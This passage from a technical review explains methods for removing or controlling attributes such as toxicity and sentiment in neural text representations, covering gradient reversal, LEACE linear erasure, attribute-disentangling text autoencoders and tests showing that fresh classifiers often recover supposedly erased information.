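Strong collapse did not appear even when a model was trained only to classify toxicity, with no need to predict words. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned the text encoder BERT on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, for more than three times the usual number of steps. The spread within classes, relative to the distance between them, fell early and then stayed roughly level. Where collapse does occur, it may be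 confined to the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports image classifiers that collapsed on training images but not on test images, and settings where more collapse went with worse test performance. Tight clusters of training texts are therefore poor evidence that a cooperative discriminator has separated toxicity in general.

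### Reversing the gradient

Changing one sign turns cooperation into opposition. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted image classifiers trained on one kind of picture to work on another. Their network computes a feature vector and passes it to two classifiers, one for the content of the image and one for the kind of picture. The weights θ that produce the features follow

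θ ← θ − μ(∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_disc/∂θ)

where μ is the step size and λ sets the strength of the opposition. The discriminator itself still trains to lower L_disc. To get both behaviours from ordinary software, Ganin and Lempitsky put a gradient reversal layer between the features and the discriminator. It passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. They note that without the minus sign training would make the two kinds of picture more distinguishable, which is the cooperative case.

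With toxicity as the label, the push on a hidden state becomes +ηλ(p − y)w. When λ = 1, the text at (1, 0.2) now moves to (0.731, 0.2). The push gets stronger as the toxic text crosses the boundary to the non-toxic side. There the discriminator is confidently wrong, so anyone could still recover the label by swapping its predictions.

The discriminator has to keep training to correct this, and it and the hidden states can cycle without converging. In a one-dimensional example, the toxic text is at a, the non-toxic text is at −a, and w is the discriminator's only weight. With very small steps, a changes at the rate −λ(1 − p)w and w at the rate 2(1 − p)a, so 2a² + λw² stays constant. The pair (a, w) circles the solution a = w = 0 without reaching it, and with larger simultaneous steps it spirals outwards. This example needs something extra, such as weight decay on the discriminator, to converge,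 although Ganin and Lempitsky describe their updates as converging to a saddle point.

*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) changes the encoder's target instead. The discriminator trains as before, but the encoder, which produces the features, maximises the entropy of the discriminator's prediction, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. The gradient of this entropy with respect to h is −z p(1 − p)w. The table gives the push on a toxic text's hidden state as a multiple of w, with η = λ = 1.

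| Reading z | Probability of "toxic" | Cooperative | Reversed gradient | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0.73 | +0.27 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | +0.73 | −0.73 | +0.20 |

Maximising the discriminator's entropy moves a text's hidden state to the decision boundary and keeps it there. The formula does not contain the label y, so the encoder can also learn from unlabelled text. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) splits the representation in two and trains one part to predict the target attribute and the other to push an adversary's prediction of that attribute towards the uniform distribution. This produces the separation that disentanglement aims for, at least as far as the adversary can measure it.

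### What a defeated classifier leaves behind

Suppose two texts have hidden states (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), and the discriminator uses only the first coordinate. The model can move the hidden states to (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), where the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both. A new classifier that uses the second coordinate still separates them perfectly.

Neither form of adversarial training would have changed the second coordinate, since both move hidden states only by multiples of w = (1, 0). Letting the discriminator read both coordinates helps only if it trains well enough to find the second one. With a weight vector of length one, the highest probability it can give the correct label on the remaining texts is p = 0.55, for a loss of 0.598 against 0.693 for guessing. On a training curve, the discriminator therefore looks little better than guessing, even though it classifies every text correctly.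 A newly fitted classifier with larger weights would give the correct labels higher probabilities, which is why the test for leakage uses one. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) found such leakage in trained text encoders.

### When no linear classifier can succeed

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean hidden state.

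One direction follows from convexity. A linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean, so if the means coincide it cannot beat a constant. The gradient gives the other direction. Start the discriminator at w = 0, with p equal to the share π of toxic texts. Its average gradient with respect to w is then

π(1 − π)(μ₀ − μ₁)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the toxic and non-toxic means. Unless the means coincide, this is not zero and the discriminator can improve. Equal means are therefore also where adversarial training against a linear discriminator can come to rest.

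Many edits would make the means equal, including replacing every hidden state with zero. LEACE picks the affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, that changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance. It first whitens them, rescaling so that they vary equally in all directions and without correlation. It then projects out the direction in which the class means differ, and undoes the whitening. For a yes-or-no attribute the three steps reduce to

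r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ = μ₁ − μ₀, μ is the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, assumed invertible. The edit measures toxicity with one vector, Σ⁻¹δ, and subtracts along another, δ.

Suppose two equally large classes have means (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), and that within each class the coordinates vary independently with variances 1 and 0.04. LEACE subtracts (0.5h₁ + 2.5h₂) × (1, 0.2) from a state (h₁, h₂). The second coordinate gets the larger weight because it is less noisy. Projecting at right angles to (1, 0.2) would also make the means equal, but the mean squared change would be 2.00 instead of 1.56. The LEACE map minimizes the mean squared change under every inner product, so it avoids the arbitrary choice of inner product that makes claims about orthogonal attributes hard to interpret.

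A common form of steering deletes the hidden state's component along an attribute direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is the same as LEACE when the hidden states have mean zero and are white. Otherwise, such steering generally changes the hidden states more than it needs to.

Iterative nullspace projection is an earlier, cruder method. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes it as fitting a linear classifier, projecting out the classifier's weight vector and repeating. The weights don't reflect the attribute alone. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), the probe put weight on other features even under the most favourable conditions the paper could construct for learning only the attribute. When the LEACE team removed part-of-speech information from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty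 rounds of iterative nullspace projection deleted 360, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

Erasing an attribute that a language model relies on makes its predictions worse, even when the edit is minimal. When LEACE erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting equally many random directions left it at 0.69. The LEACE edits were fitted in layer order because each one changes what later layers receive. Toxicity is a much narrower attribute than part of speech, so this result is weak evidence of how much erasing toxicity would raise the loss.

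### Why nonlinear classifiers may still succeed

Two classes can have equal means but different distributions. If half the toxic texts lie at 1 on some coordinate, half at −1, and all non-toxic texts at 0, both classes have mean 0. The rule "toxic if the absolute value exceeds 0.5" still classifies every text correctly. The MLP in the next layer can compute an absolute value, so a linear classifier could detect toxicity again one layer later.

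*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes an uncomfortable choice between linear erasure, which is provable but incomplete, and most nonlinear methods, which erase more but have weaker guarantees. It proposes an autoencoder with its own guarantees, but these hold under stated conditions for the whole population of texts, and a practitioner has only a sample. *Obliviator* also targets nonlinear statistical dependence directly. *LEACE* expresses doubt that any edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the hidden state could contain the label in encrypted form.

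The linear guarantee holds exactly only on the texts used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that on new data, the remaining squared difference between the class means, measured after whitening, is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of fitting examples. Using four times as many labelled texts would therefore reduce it to about a quarter.

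### The cost when attribute and task are correlated

In the earlier collection of 100 comments, toxicity and group mention usually occur together. If the task is to detect group mention, with a score of 1 for comments that mention a group and 0 for the rest, the average score is 0.8 for toxic comments and 0.2 for non-toxic ones. The score therefore provides information about toxicity even if the hidden state contains nothing else about it.

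Linear erasure must make those averages equal. If it keeps the gap of 1 between comments with and without a group mention, it has to lower every toxic comment by 0.6 relative to the non-toxic ones:

| Comment | Number | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic and group | 40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Group, not toxic | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Toxic, no group | 10 | 0 | −0.6 |

Both averages are now 0.2. But among comments that mention a group, the score now separates toxic from non-toxic perfectly, which it did not do before. The gap between the two most common kinds of comment has also shrunk from 1 to 0.4. He and colleagues derive a formula for how erasure changes a score with bell-shaped errors. If the score originally ranked the group-mentioning comment above the other in 92 per cent of pairs, the formula gives 79 per cent after erasure.

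They prove that this conflict is unavoidable. When a yes-or-no task label and an attribute are correlated, no representation can hide the attribute from linear classifiers overall, hide it among examples with the same task label, and keep any linear signal for the task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) modifies LEACE to also preserve the representation's covariance with the task label. This protects the task signal, but the theorem implies that a linear classifier can still detect the attribute among examples with at least one of the two task labels.

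He and colleagues propose erasing the attribute only within each task group and accepting the correlation that remains. For toxicity, this would mean equalising toxic and non-toxic comments separately among those that mention a group and those that do not, which requires labels for both toxicity and group mentions. They tested the method on images. In chest X-rays, where the presence of a chest tube was strongly correlated with the diagnosis of a collapsed lung, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost after LEACE was applied.

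Perfect erasure, which hides an attribute from nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones, limits how much other information a representation can keep. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that the most information about the original representation X that can survive is H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once the attribute A is known. If X records only toxicity and group mention in the 100 comments, the limit is 0.72 bits. Group mention alone carries 1 bit, so some of that information must be lost. The loss can be small in practice. When the LEACE team linearly erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

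### What the three set-ups reward

A discriminator can train jointly with the model, stay frozen, or train against the model. The three losses reward different things.

| Set-up | What lowers the model's loss | What the loss ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, cooperative | Toxicity is easy to read along a direction that both can adjust | Further traces of toxicity in other directions |
| Frozen | The hidden state lies on the desired side of one fixed boundary | Any movement that leaves w·h unchanged |
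| Adversarial | The current discriminator predicts badly | Traces of toxicity that this discriminator misses |

Joint training rewards only the detection of toxicity. It does not train the model to write less toxic text, because a toxic text that the discriminator clearly recognises as toxic has a low loss. Reducing toxicity requires a further step that uses the resulting direction.

A frozen discriminator can supply that pressure if training sets the desired label to "non-toxic" for every text. Each hidden state then moves by −ηpw, so the states that the discriminator rates most toxic move furthest. But adding the same large vector to every hidden state could also make this loss small, and a probe refitted with a new constant b would still classify the texts as well as before. Experiments that fine-tune models against frozen probes therefore have to fit new probes to check for this.

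Adversarial training closes that loophole because the discriminator keeps training as the hidden states change. Of the three, only adversarial training rewards removing information about toxicity, so only it penalises the model for keeping useful information correlated with toxicity. None of the three rewards the model for changing toxicity information alone. The next-token loss protects information about topic, dialect or group mentions only as far as that information helps predict the text, so stronger protection requires a separate loss term and labels for those attributes.

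## Text autoencoders trained to separate an attribute from content

Much of the early work on controlling text used autoencoders, because they let a researcher choose in advance where an attribute will go. An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses a sentence x into one vector z, its code, and the decoder writes the sentence out again from z, word by word. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

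−Σ log p(xₜ | z, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

If a few coordinates of z carried all the sentiment and nothing else, we could encode a complaint about a meal, replace those coordinates with values typical of praise, and decode a compliment about the same meal. Most of the experiments use sentiment because online reviews come with star ratings, and only the later ones use toxicity.

A plain autoencoder leaves gaps in its latent space, and a point between two codes may decode to nonsense. A variational autoencoder (VAE) fills the gaps. Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each coordinate, the decoder works from a random sample, and the loss includes a penalty:

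L_VAE = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for the sentence, p(z) is a standard normal distribution in every coordinate, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z | x) is from p(z). For one coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). This is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a coordinate with those values for every sentence carries no information. Training can produce such coordinates because the decoder can predict many words from the preceding ones without using the code. Researchers call this posterior collapse and often counter it by phasing in the KL penalty slowly.

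The bell-curve prior is also round, like the cloud in the rotation example, so it doesn't favor a code with sentiment in one coordinate over a code that mixes sentiment with formality. A common remedy, described in *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2021), is to multiply the penalty by a number above 1. This encourages disentangled coordinates but makes reconstruction worse. *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* (2019) reported that such methods, which use no labels, had worked on images but had not produced controlled text. Most designs for text therefore use labels.

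### A discriminator that checks the generated sentence

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, gave the decoder two codes. The code c holds attributes chosen in advance, such as sentiment and tense, and z holds everything else. Their discriminator reads sentences, not codes. Training begins with an ordinary VAE on unlabelled sentences, with c set at random, and then repeats four steps:

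1. The discriminator D learns to predict c from labelled sentences, and from sentences that the decoder has written for a known c.
2. The VAE reconstructs real sentences, taking z from the encoder and c from the discriminator.
3. The decoder G writes a sentence from a random z and c, and its loss rises if the discriminator cannot recover c: L_c = −E[log q_D(c | G(z, c))].
4. The encoder E reads the same sentence, and the decoder's loss rises if the encoder cannot recover z: L_z = −E[log q_E(z | G(z, c))].

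The decoder minimises L_VAE + 0.1 L_c + 0.1 L_z, while the encoder trains on L_VAE alone.

Steps 3 and 4 need a gradient that passes through the generated words, but choosing a word blocks it. Raising a word's score slightly usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Hu and colleagues replaced each chosen word with the softmax probabilities of all words, and fed the networks the average of the word vectors, weighted by those probabilities. They also divided the scores by a temperature τ, which they lowered during training. Suppose "good" has a score of 2 and "fine" a score of 1. At τ = 1 the mixture is 73 per cent "good", and at τ = 0.1 it is 99.995 per cent "good", which is almost a real word. But the derivative of that probability with respect to the score, p(1 − p)/τ, falls from 0.197 to 0.0005, so the decoder would learn very little if training started at a low temperature.

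L_z is an early attempt to train for selective change without labels for the other attributes. It can fail to penalize unwanted changes, as in the earlier example of toxicity and formality. If the encoder computes w, which is formality with its sign reversed for toxic texts, a decoder that makes every formal text casual whenever c changes still minimizes L_z.

The training text was 1.4 million sentences from film reviews, each at most 15 words long. A separate classifier with 90 per cent accuracy then labelled the sentiment of 30,000 generated sentences. The table shows the percentage with the intended sentiment, next to the result for an earlier VAE that learned from the same labels by reconstruction only.

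| Sentiment labels | With the discriminator | Reconstruction only |
|---|---|---|
| 2,837 sentences | 85.1 | 82.2 |
| 250 sentences | 70.7 | 67.9 |
| 2,700 single words | 70.1 | 66.0 |

The discriminator adds only three or four points, but labels on single words work impressively, about as well as 250 labelled sentences. For tense, the labelled data were 5,250 words and phrases such as "was" and "will be". Hu and colleagues reported only examples for tense, with no accuracy figure. In one, "this was one of the outstanding thrillers of the last decade" became "this will be one of the great thrillers of the all time".

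The evidence for selective change also consists of examples. With L_z, switching the sentiment turned "the film is strictly routine!" into "the film is full of imagination." Without it, "the acting is bad." became "the movie is so much fun." The difference is plausible, but the paper lists failures in which other attributes also changed, and nobody counted how often this happened.

### Hiding the attribute from the content code

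In *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) train an adversarial discriminator to tell positive sentences from negative ones using the code. They train the encoder both to make the discriminator fail, as in Ganin and Lempitsky's method, and to let the decoder reconstruct the sentence from the resulting content code and a sentiment label.

On restaurant reviews from Yelp, a classifier labelled only 48.3 per cent of the rewritten sentences with the intended sentiment. A second version reached 78.4 per cent. Its discriminators compare two sets of the decoder's hidden states, those produced while rewriting a sentence and those produced on real sentences of the target sentiment. Hu and colleagues' model reached 83.5 per cent. Human judges found that both models reversed the sentiment and kept the meaning only about half as often, in 41.5 per cent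 of cases for the second version and 41.0 per cent for Hu and colleagues' model.

The method assumes that the positive and negative sentences have the same distribution of content, which is doubtful for toxicity. If toxic comments mention social groups more often than non-toxic ones, matching the codes would also remove information about whether a comment mentions a group.

Even when the assumption holds, matching two populations does not determine which sentence corresponds to which. Shen and colleagues show that if content follows a spherical Gaussian, a style that only rotates it cannot be recovered. They claim that this problem disappears for a mixture of Gaussians with different shapes, but their proof overlooks reflections, which leave a mixture unchanged if it is symmetric about an axis. The flip in formality that L_z does not detect is a reflection of this kind.

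Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer in Text*, used the maximum-entropy form of adversarial training with either a separate decoder for each style or a single decoder that takes a learned style vector. They argued for scoring content as well as style. They measured content by the cosine similarity between pooled word vectors of the input and output.

Among models that converted between titles of scientific papers and news headlines, those that changed the style more often preserved less content. With separate decoders and a code of 32 numbers, 99 per cent of outputs had the target style and the content score was 0.83. With 128 numbers, 84 per cent had the target style and the content score was 0.87. Models with a style vector kept more content, but only 27 to 60 per cent of their outputs had the target style. A high content score is easy to get, since random pairs of product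 reviews scored 0.863. One model turned "luxury fashion takes on fitness technology" into "foreign banking carbon on fitness technology".

John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, combined cooperative and adversarial discriminators. They objected that earlier methods constrained only the style, and that nothing showed the latent space of Hu and colleagues to be disentangled. Their encoder splits the code into a style vector s of 8 numbers and a content vector u of 128. The loss is

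J = J_rec + 10 J₁ − J₂ + 3 J₃ − 0.03 J₄

where J_rec is the plain or variational autoencoder loss and the other terms are:

- J₁, the cross-entropy of a linear classifier that predicts sentiment from s
- J₂, the entropy of an adversary's prediction of sentiment from u
- J₃, the cross-entropy of a classifier that predicts the sentence's words from u
- J₄, the entropy of an adversary's prediction of those words from s.

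Each adversary trains on its own cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is not passed back to the encoder. J₃ and J₄ require a definition of content. John and colleagues defined it as each word's share of the sentence, leaving out function words and words from a sentiment dictionary. To change the sentiment, they replaced s with the average style vector of the target class and decoded it together with the original u.

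The table shows how removing terms from the loss affects results on Yelp. Word overlap is the number of words the input and output share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined.

| Terms added to the autoencoder loss | Intended sentiment (%) | Word overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 47.2 |
| J₁ | 76.7 | 33.1 |
| J₂ | 78.2 | 23.0 |
| J₁ and J₂ | 91.2 | 17.1 |
| All four | 93.4 | 47.3 |

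With only the two sentiment terms, the model changed sentiment well but preserved content poorly. Adding the content terms raised word overlap back to the level of an autoencoder that hardly changes sentiment. This is the clearest result in the early literature, and it agrees with the theory that a discriminator for one attribute does not protect the others. On Amazon reviews, the full model changed the sentiment in 82.2 per cent of cases, but word overlap was only 19.6 per cent.

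The dictionary trick would work poorly for toxicity. Many slurs name a group, so excluding a list of toxic words from the definition of content would also exclude some mentions of groups, and the loss would no longer train the model to preserve them.

John and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict sentiment from each part of the code. On Amazon, in the VAE version, accuracy was 81.0 per cent from s and 69.3 per cent from the content vector u, compared with 51.2 per cent from always guessing the more common class. The content vector therefore leaked substantial information about sentiment, since 69.3 is about 60 per cent of the way from 51.2 to 81.0, although John and colleagues describe it as only slightly better than guessing. The rewriting succeeded despite this leakage. On Yelp, the same calculation gives about a quarter.

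*Control, Generate, Augment* (2020) extended the adversarial approach to several attributes at once, using one discriminator trained to predict the whole attribute vector from z.

### Changing the structure of the code

A decoder that works directly from separated codes has a practical problem. People praise and criticise the same thing in different words, and a content code stripped of everything correlated with sentiment may lack what the decoder needs to choose them. *Fine-grained Sentiment Controlled Text Generation* (2020) therefore uses two layers of codes in a model called DE-VAE. The upper code z_f has a factored prior, meaning that its coordinates are independent, and the last coordinate is reserved for sentiment. The decoder writes from a lower, entangled code z_s, which the model computes from z_f:

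p(z_f, z_s) = p(z_f¹) p(z_f²) … p(z_fᵈ) · p(z_s | z_f)

An edit to one coordinate of z_f can therefore change many coordinates of z_s, and the wording can adapt to the new sentiment.

In CTVAE, Samanta, Agrawal and Ganguly (2021), in *A Hierarchical VAE for Calibrating Attributes while Generating Text using Normalizing Flow*, connected the two codes with reversible layers, so that nothing is lost in either direction. Let a be the coordinate for the attribute and u the remaining coordinates. One layer computes

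a′ = a · σ₁(u) + μ₁(u)

u′ = u · σ₂(a′) + μ₂(a′)

where small networks compute the functions μ and σ. To reverse the layer, we recover u from u′ and a′ by subtracting μ₂(a′) and dividing by σ₂(a′), and then recover a in the same way. The networks themselves need not be invertible. CTVAE stacks three such layers. Replacing them with two separately trained networks, one for each direction, reduced success at rewriting Yelp reviews from 72 to 51 per cent.

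A logistic regression on the reserved coordinate alone predicted sentiment on Yelp with 85 per cent accuracy, while one on the next most correlated coordinate reached 52 per cent. This is good evidence that sentiment can be detected from a single coordinate, but only a weak test of whether it leaks into the others, because a classifier that used all the other coordinates together might do much better than any one of them. The factored prior does not rule this out, since real codes match it only approximately.

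Samanta and colleagues also tested rewriting on hate speech, the closest these experiments come to toxicity. Their data paired hateful posts from the social network Gab with replies written to counter them. They counted a rewrite as successful if a classifier gave it the target label and it stayed close in meaning to the original, as measured by BERT vectors. They allowed each model ten attempts per post.

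| Model | New text with the intended label (%) | Hateful rewritten as non-hateful (%) | Non-hateful rewritten as hateful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence discriminator (2017) | 50 | 22 | 30 |
| Adversarial split code (2018) | 98 | 12 | 5 |
| CTVAE | 98 | 58 | 31 |

The adversarial model of John and colleagues could write both hate speech and counter-speech almost perfectly, but it could rarely turn one into the other while keeping the meaning. A method that edits an entangled code directly came close to CTVAE, succeeding on 55 per cent of hateful posts. The data limit what these figures can show, because counter-speech differs from hate speech in purpose as well as in hatefulness. In one example, CTVAE turned an insult about political grandstanding into "not sure of your political points. thanks.", which replies to the insult rather than rewording it politely.

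A different way to protect content is to encode each rewritten sentence again. Sha and Lukasiewicz, in *Text Attribute Control via Closed-Loop Disentanglement* (2024), split a sentence's code into a style vector s and a content vector u, swap s for a vector of another style, decode, and pass the result back through the encoder. The new style vector should resemble the one they swapped in, and the new content vector u′ should resemble the original u more than it resembles the content vectors uᵢ of the other sentences in the training batch. For content, the loss is

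−log [exp(u′ · u / τ) / Σᵢ exp(u′ · uᵢ / τ)]

where the sum includes the original sentence. This is a contrastive loss. Take a batch of three with τ = 1. If u′ has a dot product of 2 with its own original and 0 with the others, the loss is 0.24. If all content vectors are identical, it is 1.10. Minimising the squared distance between u′ and u would not penalise identical vectors at all, and when Sha and Lukasiewicz made that substitution, a score for the wording shared between input and output fell from 22.5 to 15.6 on Yelp.

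With the contrastive loss, 95.1 per cent of rewritten Yelp sentences had the intended sentiment, against 93.4 per cent for the model of John and colleagues, which scored 17.9 for shared wording. Each pass through the training data took about half as long, because there were no adversaries. On online comments labelled with six emotions, 89.6 per cent of outputs had the intended emotion. But the same encoder is used to produce and check the rewrites, as in L_z, so if it consistently misrepresents an attribute, rewrites that reflect that error will still pass the check.

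### Searching a latent space attached to a pretrained model

The earlier autoencoders produced short, often clumsy sentences because their decoders were trained only on the reviews. By 2022, researchers were using pretrained language models as decoders. *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs* (2022) introduced LatentOps, which attaches a compact latent space to an adapted GPT-2. Any set of attribute classifiers on the latent vectors defines an energy, a number that is low when the classifiers detect the desired attributes. Vectors with lower energy have higher probability. LatentOps samples a vector from this distribution by following a differential equation from a random starting point, then decodes it into text. Adding an attribute requires another classifier but no change to the decoder.

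Decoding the point halfway between the centre of the positive sentences and the centre of the sports sentences may not produce a positive sentence about sport. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, point out that there may be no sentences near that point. Suppose most positive sentences lie near (0, 0) and a few near (4, 0), while most sports sentences lie near (4, 4) and a few near (4, 0.4). The centres are roughly (0, 0) and (4, 4), so the midpoint is roughly (2, 2), where there are no sentences. Positive sentences about sport are around (4, 0.2).

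Their search uses the training sentences to find such regions. It starts from many candidate points. For each desired attribute, it averages the K training sentences nearest to the candidate. It then averages the results across attributes and moves the candidate there. In the example, a candidate at (3, 1) has its nearest positive sentences near (4, 0) and its nearest sports sentences near (4, 0.4), so it moves to (4, 0.2) in one step. After several rounds, the search keeps the best candidate, and a small network converts it into a prefix, a set of vectors that steers an unchanged language model.

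The encoder's loss has three parts: the reconstruction error, the error of a cooperative classifier for each group of attributes, and the distance between the centres of the data sets. Gu and colleagues need the third part because their sentiment, topic and toxicity labels come from film reviews, news and Wikipedia comments respectively. Without it, the encoder could place the three sources so far apart that there would be no overlap between them to find.

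They asked for non-toxic text with a given sentiment and topic, and averaged the three success rates. The search scored 87.4 per cent with K = 200 and 75.5 per cent with K = 5,000, where it reduces to taking the midpoint of the centres. GeDi, which instead adjusts the language model's next-word probabilities, scored 81.4 per cent.

The exception was detoxification, where Perspective rated 90.7 per cent of the search's outputs as non-toxic and 94.2 per cent of GeDi's, although human raters slightly preferred the search. The search scored lower than GeDi only with negative sentiment, where an average of 85.7 per cent of its outputs were non-toxic, compared with 93.5 per cent of GeDi's. With positive sentiment, the figures were 95.8 and 94.9 per cent. Perspective may confuse negativity with toxicity, but that should have affected GeDi at least as much, because GeDi produced the requested negative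 sentiment more often. The search's larger drop between positive and negative sentiment therefore points to real entanglement in the latent space.

A high detoxification score also means little on its own here, because the prompts were not chosen to provoke toxic text. When Gu and colleagues removed the attribute classifiers from training, 96.0 per cent of outputs were non-toxic, the best figure in their comparison. But the model then produced the intended sentiment only 49.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and perplexity rose from 28 to 473. Its outputs were non-toxic because it could no longer write coherent text.

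*Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) reshapes the space instead of searching it. A normalizing flow, a chain of reversible layers like those in CTVAE, maps each latent vector v to a point F(v) in a second space, where every attribute has a simple bell-curve distribution π. The density of an attribute in the original space is then

p(v | attribute) = π(F(v) | attribute) · |det ∂F/∂v|

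The last factor measures how much F stretches the space near v. It is the same for every attribute, so it cancels when we compare two of them. A point where "positive" and "sport" are equally likely in the simple space therefore corresponds to one where they are equally likely in the original space, which makes averaging centres reasonable again.

The paper also guarantees that the mapping preserves attributes, but this guarantee is trivial. The paper counts a point as having an attribute wherever the attribute's density is above zero, and a Gaussian density is above zero everywhere, so every point counts as having every attribute.

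In tests with one attribute at a time, sampling around the non-toxic centre gave 90.7 per cent non-toxic text, compared with 94.6 per cent for LatentOps. Moving slightly past that centre, directly away from the toxic centre, raised the figure to 95.7 per cent with almost no change in perplexity. This resembles steering with a difference of class means, but in a space built to make such steps safe. The tests do not show whether the step also affected topic or sentiment.

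Using a pretrained model also improved the contrastive approach. When Sha and Lukasiewicz built a version on T5, Google's pretrained encoder-decoder, the share of Yelp rewrites with the intended sentiment rose from 95.1 to 98.5 per cent, and the rewrites kept slightly more of the original wording. The sparse autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues tested in 2025 learn from the hidden states of an already trained language model without attribute labels, so researchers have to find the attribute among the learned features afterwards.

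## Tests of whether adversarial training removes an attribute, and whether control needs it

During adversarial training, the discriminator's accuracy usually falls towards chance, but this doesn't prove that the attribute has gone. The fresh-classifier test checks whether it has. After training, the experimenter freezes the encoder, runs labelled texts through it, fits a new classifier to the resulting vectors and measures its accuracy on other texts. If the new classifier succeeds, the attribute is still in the vectors. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the attribute has gone, because the classifier may have been too simple or badly trained.

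### A new classifier on a frozen encoder

*Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) ran the test on an adversarial autoencoder for reviews, similar to the style-vector model of Fu and colleagues. The new classifier had the same architecture as the discriminator, a small three-layer network. The adversarial weight sets how strongly training rewards the encoder for making the discriminator fail.

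| Adversarial weight | Discriminator during training (%) | New classifier afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5 | 93.8 |
| 0.001 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| 0.01 | 75.5 | 91.3 |
| 0.03 | 61.2 | 93.5 |
| 0.1 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| 1 | 52.8 | 86.1 |
| 10 | 51.9 | 85.2 |

With a weight of 1, the discriminator did little better than chance, but the new classifier still recovered the sentiment 86.1 per cent of the time. If chance is 50 per cent, adversarial training removed less than a fifth of the new classifier's advantage over chance. With a weight of 0.1, it did not measurably reduce that advantage. A classifier given the reviews themselves reached 97.7 per cent.

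Even with a weight of 0, when the encoder wasn't trained against the discriminator, the discriminator scored four points below the new classifier, probably because a discriminator trained alongside an encoder has to fit vectors that keep changing. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from legitimate content, since a code that recorded only the type of restaurant would predict sentiment slightly if some types got better reviews. But such correlations seem very unlikely to explain 36 points.

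Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, also found that it is often easy to fool the discriminator without removing the attribute. They used the style-vector model of Fu and colleagues to reverse the sentiment of Yelp reviews, but a classifier detected the requested sentiment in only 8.7 per cent of the outputs. Most outputs were close paraphrases of the input. The decoder had received the opposite label, so it must have taken the original sentiment from the code that was meant to lack it.

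### Hiding who wrote a tweet

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg tried to remove information about a tweet's author from an encoder's output. After deleting emojis and mentions from the tweets, they trained encoders to predict either whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji or whether it had mentioned another user. Using gradient reversal, they also trained an adversary to predict the author's race, gender or age from the encoder's output. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time and the task label would not help predict the attribute.

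The table shows how often a new classifier recovered the attribute. The third column gives the accuracy of a network trained to predict the attribute directly from the tweets.

| Task | Attribute | Direct training (%) | Encoder without adversary (%) | Encoder with adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
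| Mention | Age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50 per cent in every case. Adversarial training removed about three-fifths of the new classifier's advantage over chance in the first row, but only about a sixth for gender. A model inferred the race labels from the author's location and words, so the labels largely reflect dialect. This makes race unusually easy to detect in this data.

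Elazar and Goldberg ruled out one explanation, that the encoder had overfitted and hidden the attribute only in the training tweets. They fitted new classifiers to nine-tenths of those tweets, and these still reached 58.1 to 64.3 per cent accuracy on the rest. On unseen tweets, recovery of race from the sentiment encoder rose from 56.0 to 59.7 per cent. Rare words may contribute, since training seldom updates their vectors. The tweets that new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than the tweets on which they disagreed.

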